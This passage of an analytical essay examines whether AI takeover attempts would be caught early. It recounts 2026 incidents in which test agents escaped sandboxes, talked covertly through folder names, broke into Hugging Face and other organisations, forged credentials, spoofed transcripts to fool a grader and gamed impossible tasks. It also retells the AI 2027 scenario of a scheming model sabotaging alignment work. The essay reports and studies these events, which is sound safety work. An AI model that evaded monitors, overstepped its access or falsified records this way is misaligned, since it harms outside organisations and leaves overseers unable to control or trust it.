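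Lermen argues more generally that scientists usually study things that do not understand the experiment. An apple falls the same way whoever measures it. But a very clever AI could predict what people would conclude from its failure and choose the failure that misled them most.

Staging a failure would be a gamble, though. It would show people that AIs attempt takeovers, and they might respond by searching every data centre or banning the technology. The AI would have to predict politics well to benefit, and the AIs that strike first in titotal's model are the ones that predict badly. Genuine failures should therefore come before staged ones, at least if there are many AIs and none is far ahead of the rest. Investigators would still need evidence beyond the AI's own behaviour to conclude that a safeguard had stopped an attack, since the AI might have chosen to stop.

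### The assumptions that matter most

The similarity of the AIs matters more than their number. Cutting the number of plotters from a thousand to ten delays the first attack by about 3.4 years on average, but there is still almost no chance that they all wait long enough. If there are a thousand plotters but 90% of their error is shared, the first attack is delayed by 4.4 years on average, and the chance that they all wait long enough rises to one in seven.

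The result also depends on the size of the errors, which nobody knows. With a standard deviation of half a year instead of two years, the first of a thousand independent AIs would attack around year 8.4, when it was nearly ready. titotal thinks two years is generous to the AIs, because people's answers to comparably hard questions vary much more. If the AIs' guesses differed by factors of ten or a hundred, some of them might attack almost immediately.

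There is therefore good reason to expect an early, bungled attempt if many different AIs improve gradually and cannot secretly confer, but little if the world runs on copies of one or two models. The thousand plotters would then behave much more like the single patient AI of the treacherous turn.

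## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to score well on a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI was running. An agent is an AI model that can run commands on a computer by itself, sometimes for days. The software developer Willison (2026) called the intrusion an accidental cyberattack, which is fair in that OpenAI didn't intend it, although the agents broke in on purpose.

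The agents were trying to pass a test, not to take over, and they were fairly careful with what they broke into. Fortune (2026) reports that whenever they sent a destructive command to a cloud provider, they used an option that only simulates the command. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The case is a rare test of the two maxims with AI agents as the intruders, because the companies on both sides published much of what they had noticed and when. It also bears on the weak point in titotal's argument for expecting early, bungled attacks, because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model and they found a way to confer.

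### The test and the way out

The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. Two models took part in the intrusion. One was a very persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI sells a version of it.

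OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox with no direct internet connection and no approved way to contact other agents. To install software, the agents used a shared server inside OpenAI that stores software packages. They found previously unknown flaws in the server and used it to pass requests to the internet. They also left each other messages on it, disguised as folder names.

Many of the agents looked for a way around the test because their task could not be done. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained the research model to keep going for a long time, so it rarely gave up.

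### What people at OpenAI saw before the break-in

The message board began in training, two months before the intrusion. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own. On 26 May agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and saw agents going online without permission. OpenAI's account describes no response.

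On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the server. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents ran their own code on the server and shared credentials through it for another week.

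Late on 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server and triggered another alert. This time responders found an unauthorised account and add-on programs that let the agents run commands, and they concluded that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server with the known flaw blocked, and reported the flaw to the software's developer. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet recognise that there was a message board or why it mattered. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

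The rebuild deleted the old messages, and the first three attempts to reach the internet through the new server failed. But an agent got through only about three hours after the first of the new ExploitGym runs began, and by the next afternoon agents had started a new message board using a different method. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the old board, and later found that this training had rewarded improvised communication of this kind. The responders had therefore returned the repaired server to a model that had learned to look for such openings.

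### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning it uploaded a malicious dataset, which made one of Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets when it processed the file. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on a server. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator access to several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and took credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system.

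Most of the intrusion happened over a weekend. The system Hugging Face uses to sort security alerts, which relies on a language model, flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals. The company cut the agents off on Monday 13 July. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

Most of the attackers had already gone by the time Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a day and a half before the revocation, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including the ones coordinating the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, think that some outside process probably ended them, but do not know what it was. The revocation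 locked out the remaining agents. One of them saw an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded, and decided to wait until it recovered.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents had carried it out. Its analysts had first tried to study the attack with leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The attackers had no such filters. The analysts then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

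### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the announcement, but as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had touched its data.

On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests connected with the package server. The agents making these requests were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and some of them ran on a third model, also internal. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained full control of a machine and read 956 stored secrets. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, though OpenAI does not describe any attempt to disable the tool.

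The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because an intruder had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account. The two companies compared their findings and concluded that each had probably seen part of the same attack.

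OpenAI then blocked the evaluation completely, and on 21 July it announced what had happened. By 23 July it had shut down all the work it knew of that used models from the research model's family, and had locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a model. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family, which was still running with little traffic. Even when a company is looking for its own model on its own computers, it can take more than a week to find every copy.

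### What the counts show about the two maxims

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the daily totals as 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130. The agents entered Hugging Face's own systems only on the third day. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the company corrected its first account of the duration. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face.

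Most of these actions failed. A failed action took the agents a few seconds and rarely made anyone respond, so they tried something else. Guido objected to the defender's dilemma because human attackers run out of money and patience. That objection is much weaker for agents that can make an attempt every 11 seconds, as these did on average on 11 July.

However, the agents needed more than one success. They had to reach the internet, find credentials, get a server to run their code, and then move from that server to others. Only one agent had to solve each problem, because it then posted its method on the message board and others reproduced it within hours. Lohn calculated how much easier an attack becomes when a broken defence stays broken. The message board gave the agents a similar advantage by letting hundreds of them keep each other's gains.

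The agents lasted two and a half days, although the intruder's dilemma predicts that so much activity would expose them quickly. Hugging Face recorded about 12,700 actions from 11 July onwards. If each had carried an independent one in a thousand chance of bringing a response, the chance of completing them all would have been about three in a million. Some of these actions touched only machines outside Hugging Face, but even if half did, the chance would still be below 0.2%.

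The steady-rate model from the first section, in which the risk depends on time, fits this intrusion better than treating every action as a separate chance of being caught. People had to notice the signals, interpret them and decide what to do, and they don't do that a thousand times faster when an intruder acts a thousand times as often. Fortune quotes Hugging Face saying that AI agents also increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". If defenders take 60 hours on average to cut off an intruder, one who needs 13 hours to gain administrator access succeeds about 80% of the time. That average comes from a single case, so the figure is only illustrative, but it shows why speed helped the agents more than the extra evidence they left hurt them.

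The noise helped Hugging Face afterwards. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it reconstructed the attack from the attacking agents' own logs, which they had left on an outside machine. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze the logs in hours, when the work would usually take days. The company learned which credentials the intruders had touched, and its findings helped OpenAI make the connection on 20 July. Bejtlich recommended keeping records for this purpose, and here they helped identify the attacker a week after the intrusion had ended.

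### What one attempt left for the next

The group could also continue after one agent made a fatal mistake. On 9 July some agents were investigating whether they could force a test machine to restart, since that might let them replace the program they had to break into with an easier one. One agent volunteered to try a risky method, announced it on the board, and never reported back. Within about ten minutes the others had concluded that it was gone for good and warned against repeating the experiment.

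That mistake would have ended a lone intruder's attempt, but the group learned something useful from it and lost one agent that had little of its budget left. Some agents recruited others for such experiments and pressured those that hesitated, arguing that they had already spoiled their own chance of passing.

Later agents also used what earlier ones had obtained. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package server uses to sign its access passes. They left the key and the code for forging passes in a part of the server that anyone could read. Six days later, agents running on the third model in a separate run found both and made themselves a new administrator pass. OpenAI notes that they needed no hidden foothold, because they could produce new credentials whenever they wanted. Agents that arrived after 13 July also rediscovered the message board and took over its method of signing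 messages to prove who had written them.

After 5 July the defenders learned about one flaw and closed it. The agents found another way out within hours of restarting, then left their successors a working key. Shutting down a run therefore achieved less than it appeared to, unless someone searched for what the run had left behind.

### What the agents wanted

OpenAI invited outside investigators to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts, each recording an agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked.

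OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. When the attack accelerated on 11 July, more than 90% of the agents then active on the board took part.

The investigators found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's grader worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face believed that they had come to steal the solutions. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. They hoped that Hugging Face held some clues about the grader. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an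 AI classifier found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60 of them and the solutions or transcripts for about 30.

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, and many agents plainly had both motives. But the investigators' account is probably better than Hugging Face's, because they had the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only the agents' actions.

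They also understand that OpenAI used no such grader. Any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated, so the attack was unnecessary, and it does not seem to have helped. OpenAI writes that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives, but the investigators saw them become less interested in Hugging Face, partly because nothing there helped to fool the grader. Like the IRA, which could hit a target without winning its conflict, the agents broke into a well-defended company but, as far as anyone knows, got no closer to what they wanted.

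### Twelve hundred possible informers

The Real IRA's plots often failed because some of its members worked for the police. One might hope for something similar with AI agents, since only a few of 1,200 would need to object for humans to hear about the plan.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue anyway because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another decided the activity was malicious and kept out of it. When an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner from a machine it had broken into, another vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent accepted this. Some agents held back, but none told a human. The investigators found between three and six that considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it.

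titotal suggested that AIs that were not plotting might help humans against those that were. In this case even the objectors stayed silent. OpenAI had not given them an obvious way to raise an alarm, so the case does not show what they would have done with one. A reporting channel would be cheap to add, and its absence may have cost OpenAI an early warning. But agents that are copies of one model will probably tend to make the same choice about using it.

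### Records that the agents falsified

The agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to alter them. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent appeared to run one command but had arranged for something else to happen. In one test, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials like this one. Agents also tried to delete evidence from earlier in their transcripts, but had apparently not succeeded by 13 July.

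The agents almost always had the automated grader in mind, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs that they intended to deceive people. In one case, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description. But a person investigating an incident would read the same transcripts as the grader, and Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that they missed subtler falsification. The intruder's dilemma depends on an intruder leaving traces it cannot control, and these agents were learning to control some of their traces about a day after they started talking to each other.

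### How far to trust the investigation

The investigators did not examine the incidents during training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, or how OpenAI's staff responded. They also depended on OpenAI for data. The roughly 285 transcripts they had at first covered only about 30% of the relevant activity on the board. On their third visit they received a set that covered a little over 90%, and only then discovered that some agents had falsified their records.

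There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of it to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. They caught some of its errors, expect there are more, and cannot rule out that it lied to them.

The investigators' independence is also open to question, and they supply most of the evidence themselves. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used OpenAI's models free of charge, at a cost they estimate at $400,000. OpenAI agreed the seven questions with them and added one of the seven itself, on whether the evaluation had contributed to the agents' behaviour. It could remove any non-public information from the text, and it allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. METR relies on good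 relations with AI companies. The three write that they knew a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to them except where they note it.

These conflicts call for more caution about tone and omissions than about the main findings, which are unflattering to OpenAI. The larger gap is that nobody independent asked why staff let the run continue on 27 June, or why evaluations resumed two days after responders had found the compromised server. The public has only OpenAI's short account of both.

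### Cotra's reading

Speaking for herself rather than METR, Cotra has also said that she had expected to find a handful of agents that had escaped separately and gone after an answer key. She was surprised by the scale of the cooperation, the agents' willingness to sacrifice their own chances for the group, and their efforts to alter their records.

She compares the incident with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, such as a single agent editing a test so that it would pass. By that comparison, she thinks the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, beginning with the AI company itself. She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to try very hard to keep a hidden group of copies running inside the company, and that the leading agents will probably be capable of this within about six months. The hidden group might then recruit newer models,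 make sure they shared its aims, and disable the monitoring, while the company handed more and more of its work to them. Governments and armies might by then depend on the same systems. She doubts that people will get another warning as clear as this one.

"Halfway" is an impression of how much the agents' behaviour had changed, not of how many steps remain. These agents did not try to stay in OpenAI's systems for the long term, deliberately influence the training of later models, or hide from people, all of which her scenario requires. Hiding would also have made them much less capable. They made progress by exchanging tens of thousands of messages, and an earlier group had exposed itself by crashing the server with its traffic. To remain unnoticed, agents would have to communicate less, try fewer things and work more slowly.

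The agents needed to hide very little, which supports her argument. Almost eight weeks passed between late May, when a team first saw agents using the board, and 19 July, when OpenAI began shutting down the runs for good. If agents can do this much in the open, a group that tried even modestly to hide might last much longer. Her scenario also takes place inside an AI company, where the steps look like ordinary work. In this case, people there had seen the signs and let them pass.

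### Which detection stopped the agents

Hugging Face's detection ended the intrusion at Hugging Face, although the unexplained stop on 12 July had already removed most of the intruders. But Hugging Face could only secure its own systems. It did not know whose agents they were and could not switch them off. Six days later, other agents were breaking into OpenAI's systems using what the first group had left behind. OpenAI's alert of 19 July stopped them because it reached people who could end the runs and decided to do so.

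Three earlier signals had reached people in the same company. If each had independently had a 50% chance of leading someone to stop the agents, the chance of all three failing would have been only 12.5%. They more likely failed for related reasons. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so the responders on 27 June had an innocent explanation for most of what they saw. On 5 July, responders treated the problem as a compromised server, repaired it thoroughly and let the agents return. OpenAI says that agents' behaviour can fall between its categories for safety and security incidents, and that it is now settling who has the authority to pause an evaluation.

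The main difference on 19 July was therefore the decision to stop runs, which the responders began doing before they knew of any link to Hugging Face. Their colleagues had already identified the evaluation, the message board and the misuse of the server on 27 June. That was probably enough to justify stopping runs then, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face.

OpenAI says that its new monitoring, in which AI models read the agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But an alert two weeks before the break-in had not prevented it, so another a day before might not have either. OpenAI addresses this more directly with a new rule that on-call staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is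 false. The responders knew that the 27 June alert was genuine, so this rule would have required them to stop the run.

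## Other unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026

After OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, other companies began searching their own records and found that AI agents had been getting into real organisations since April. Nobody had noticed most of these intrusions at the time, so the dates give some idea of how long an agent's unauthorised actions can go undetected.

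### Anthropic's search

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The company started the review on 23 July and by the next day had found six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three organisations. In each run, Claude was supposed to attack a fictional company and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that built the test environments.

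In four of the runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the target was real, but that never made it stop.

In another run, a newer model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. It had reasoned early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then 15 real computers had run it, including one at a security company. The model stole credentials from that company and used them to gain further access. PyPI did not learn who was behind the package, and removing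 it did not invalidate the stolen credentials.

In the sixth run, an internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then worked out that the target was real and stopped. As with the agents at Hugging Face that had doubts, its decision to stop did not alert any humans to the break-in, and Anthropic learned of it only from the review.

Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its account on 30 July. According to Bejtlich, the intruder's dilemma applies only if somebody records the intruder's traces and looks at the record. Anthropic's own records had contained the evidence all along, but nobody had looked for it. Once Anthropic did, it took about a day to find.

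### The same mistake at other companies

Irregular also ran tests for other developers, and their models had internet access by mistake too. On 4 August OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a flaw in an outside service, and that Meta learned of this from Irregular. Meta announced the incident on 5 August.

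Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. According to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it found in public online repositories in the other two. Google says the model ended each intrusion when it determined that the systems were real. Irregular told Google about the incidents at the end of July, but Google confirmed them publicly only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. Google argued that the incidents had caused no harm and did not warrant disclosure.

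Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection before Anthropic's review. One company's search therefore seems to have exposed the intrusions at several others, much as FireEye's discovery of SUNBURST exposed the backdoor at other victims.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case did not involve Irregular. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine, and the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), the agent found a way to run its own commands on the portal's server. It read internal files and wrote a small test file. The portal held aggregate statistics, and neither the government nor OpenAI found any sign that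 the agent had reached patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The team emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, using an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion nine days after the email, and the public learned of it on 24 September.

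The portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests, so its defences had partly worked, but no one at the agency realised an attack was under way. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the government's investigation would also ask why its systems had failed to detect the breach. The 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email also mattered, because the flaw apparently remained open to anyone else who found it and only the agency could close it.

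### How long the actions went unnoticed

The table includes the tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, which are covered below. "Recognised" means a person understood that an AI agent had done something unauthorised.

| Agent and target | Date of the act | Recognised | Who recognised it | Had the agent already stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models, three organisations | From April | 24 July, 12 to 16 weeks after the earliest | Anthropic, from old transcripts | Yes |
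| Gemini, three companies | May | Late July, 8 to 13 weeks later | Irregular, which told Google | Yes, by its own choice |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, one outside service | No date announced | By 5 August | Irregular, which told Meta | Not known |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August, almost 8 weeks later | OpenAI, from old runs | Yes |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in UK tests, real people and projects | 25 to 28 July | 28 July, within 3 days | The institute's security team | No, staff ended the runs |

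Later acts were discovered after shorter delays, but this is weak evidence that people were getting quicker at noticing them. The developers and Irregular found most of these cases within about three weeks of OpenAI's announcement, because that was when they looked. An act in April had therefore gone unnoticed for about three months, and one in June for less than two. If the agents at Hugging Face had attracted less attention, most of these cases might still be unknown.

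Most of the delays are much longer than the 14-day median that Mandiant gives for human intruders. The comparison is loose because Mandiant's figures come from victims who called in investigators, while the developers found most of these cases by reading the agents' own records. Access to such records is a considerable advantage that defenders don't have against a foreign spy, but here the developers read them too late to stop the acts.

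Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported a fourth break-in by a Claude model on 10 September. In October OpenAI disclosed seven more incidents. In one, a research model used someone else's test cryptocurrency to put a program on a blockchain, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (2026). The same month, agents taking part in an outside firm's alignment evaluation probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says that the agents reached no private data.

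### Agents that were not hiding

Most of these agents were trying to complete the task they had been given. Anthropic found no evidence that any of its models was pursuing a goal of its own, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion fits the transcripts it describes fairly well. The Medicare agent was likewise looking for health statistics. The delays therefore measure how long people took to notice agents that made little or no effort to hide.

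### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, caught its agents taking unauthorised actions while the agents were still running. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge on two simulated networks. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to test the limits of what the models could do.

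On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. They ended every run within an hour of the alert, then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of them.

The most serious of these actions came from an agent running on Mythos 5. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities, and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve its code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The refusal protected the project but did not stop the agent, which only AISI could do. Another agent left public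 messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

Accident reports seldom record how often the same situation ended well. AISI has that information for its own challenge, in which Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. The PyPI incident alone could not show whether another model in the same position would have behaved differently.

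The experiment also gives some evidence about why agents do this. AISI had misconfigured the task in some runs, so that the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed without going beyond its limits, as with the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test. This does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents that had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly also broke the rules.

The AISI case gives a rough idea of how good the monitoring was, which the table cannot. The alert led staff to one run, and they found the other nine only by searching. If ordinary monitoring has an independent 10% chance of exposing each such run, it has a 65% chance of exposing at least one of ten. One alert was enough at AISI because staff responded by stopping everything. But a single alert is very little to base an estimate on, and more might have followed if the runs had continued.

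These percentages are also less reliable than they look. Later agents used what earlier ones had left, so the runs were not independent, and most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The percentages apply only to a hard hacking challenge with open internet access and the filters turned off. Anthropic's review found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, but it covered many kinds of test and counted only successful intrusions.

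According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American, but says it intends to work with METR on an independent review.

### Cases that nobody has found

The table includes only acts that somebody noticed. Because of this selection effect, it can show how long the known cases took to come to light, but not how likely an unauthorised act is to come to light at all.

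A calculation shows how little we can learn from the delays. Suppose people discover unauthorised acts at a steady rate, and we look at many acts 180 days after each one happened.

| True average time to discovery | Share found within 180 days | Average delay among those found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 83% | 64 days |
| 1 year | 39% | 83 days |
| 10 years | 5% | 89 days |

The average delay before discovery among the known cases barely changes whether people have found most of the acts or almost none, because acts that take longer to find are not yet in the sample. Delays of two or three months, like those in the first table, would fit either situation.

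Public counts also miss cases that companies know about but don't disclose. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted that Google had been one of the few AI developers without a disclosed security lapse. Google's public total was zero until 18 September, although the company had known of three intrusions for about seven weeks. Google may be right that no harm resulted, but its silence made such acts look rarer than they were.

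OpenAI also kept quiet about one case until outsiders found it. On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective published a report on roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

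METR has proposed that AI companies log these incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers could rerun the models involved and search training data to see how often similar behaviour had occurred. This would reduce the selection effect, because someone would be counting incidents before an accident drew attention to the problem.

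### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments, some fabricated results, and some tried to hide what they had done. The count includes only incidents that someone noticed, but it is far higher than the public cases of summer 2026 would suggest.

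METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises another conclusion, that agents used inside AI companies could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment" and might have wanted to. In a rogue deployment, agents keep operating on their own while no person knows about it. To get beyond this foothold, the agents would have to avoid detection or be able to resist removal once found.

The events of the summer suggest that a group of agents that made little effort to hide could last for weeks or months, until somebody had a reason to look, but might not last long after that. Anthropic found its three cases in a day, and OpenAI shut down every copy it knew of from its research model's family in less than two weeks. However, none of those agents was trying to resist removal.

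The searches also depended on transcripts in which agents wrote down much of their thinking. Such records may be becoming less informative. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its newer model, Astra, and found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour. If written reasoning reveals less, a search like Anthropic's would have to rely more on what an agent did, and an agent pursuing its own plan could make much of that look like ordinary work.

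## What follows when an AI is caught

OpenAI's staff did not act on three warning signs before the shutdown in July 2026, partly because hacking is normal in a hacking test. A developer might instead suspect its AI of working against it, have evidence, and have time to argue about what to do. Whether the developer stops the AI then depends on what the people deciding would lose by stopping it.

### The vote on Agent-4

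The outcome of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, depends on such a decision. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the race to build advanced AI. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. Together the copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

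Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and it treats honesty and the company's other rules as a nuisance. It does not try to escape, because it gains more by staying trusted. OpenBrain will let it design the next system, Agent-5, and it plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

Then an older system, Agent-3, tests copies of Agent-4 with random noise added and finds that they do better on some alignment research tasks. Noise should make a system worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 has been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal states also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover during unrelated jobs. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, even if it is less capable.

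OpenBrain's leaders hesitate, and a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House responds by setting up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain, and the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain adjusts its rules for the model and retrains it a little. The warning signs go away, but only because Agent-4 has become more careful. It builds Agent-5 to protect its own interests, and Agent-5 feeds the committee reassuring evidence. This includes a tool for reading AI systems' thoughts that is accurate in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. OpenBrain ignores the safety team's repeated urgent memos. By the end of 2027, humans have probably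 lost their last chance of keeping control.

In the second ending, the committee votes to slow down. It cuts copies of Agent-4 off from the shared memory they use to coordinate. Researchers ask many isolated copies the same questions and use Agent-3 to look for contradictions in the answers. This exposes Agent-4's lies, so OpenBrain shuts it down, returns to older models and builds new ones whose reasoning people can read.

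The committee starts with the same evidence in both endings. It gets proof only in the second, because there it restricts Agent-4 before it has proof. Members who insist on conclusive evidence before acting may therefore never get it.

Several pressures push the committee to keep using Agent-4. The evidence against it is circumstantial, and OpenBrain depends on it for research and even for cybersecurity. The chief executive offers a compromise, with extra safety training and monitoring at almost full speed, which lets members vote to continue without feeling that they have ignored the risk. The most influential argument is that DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is only two months behind. The committee could remove that threat only by sabotaging the Chinese project or negotiating a last-minute treaty, and both seem extreme.

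The scenario's own figures weaken the argument about DeepCent. In August, before Agent-4 was in use, AIs were speeding up research 25-fold at OpenBrain and tenfold at DeepCent. If OpenBrain went back to Agent-3, it would probably still move faster than DeepCent, unless it spent most of Agent-3's effort on the safer design. Stopping all progress would use up OpenBrain's lead in about two months, but the people arguing for Agent-4 treat going back to Agent-3 as if it had the same effect.

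The scenario is fiction, so it cannot show how likely either vote is. Kokotajlo and colleagues also think it very plausible that nobody would catch an AI like Agent-4.

### Whether better evidence would be enough

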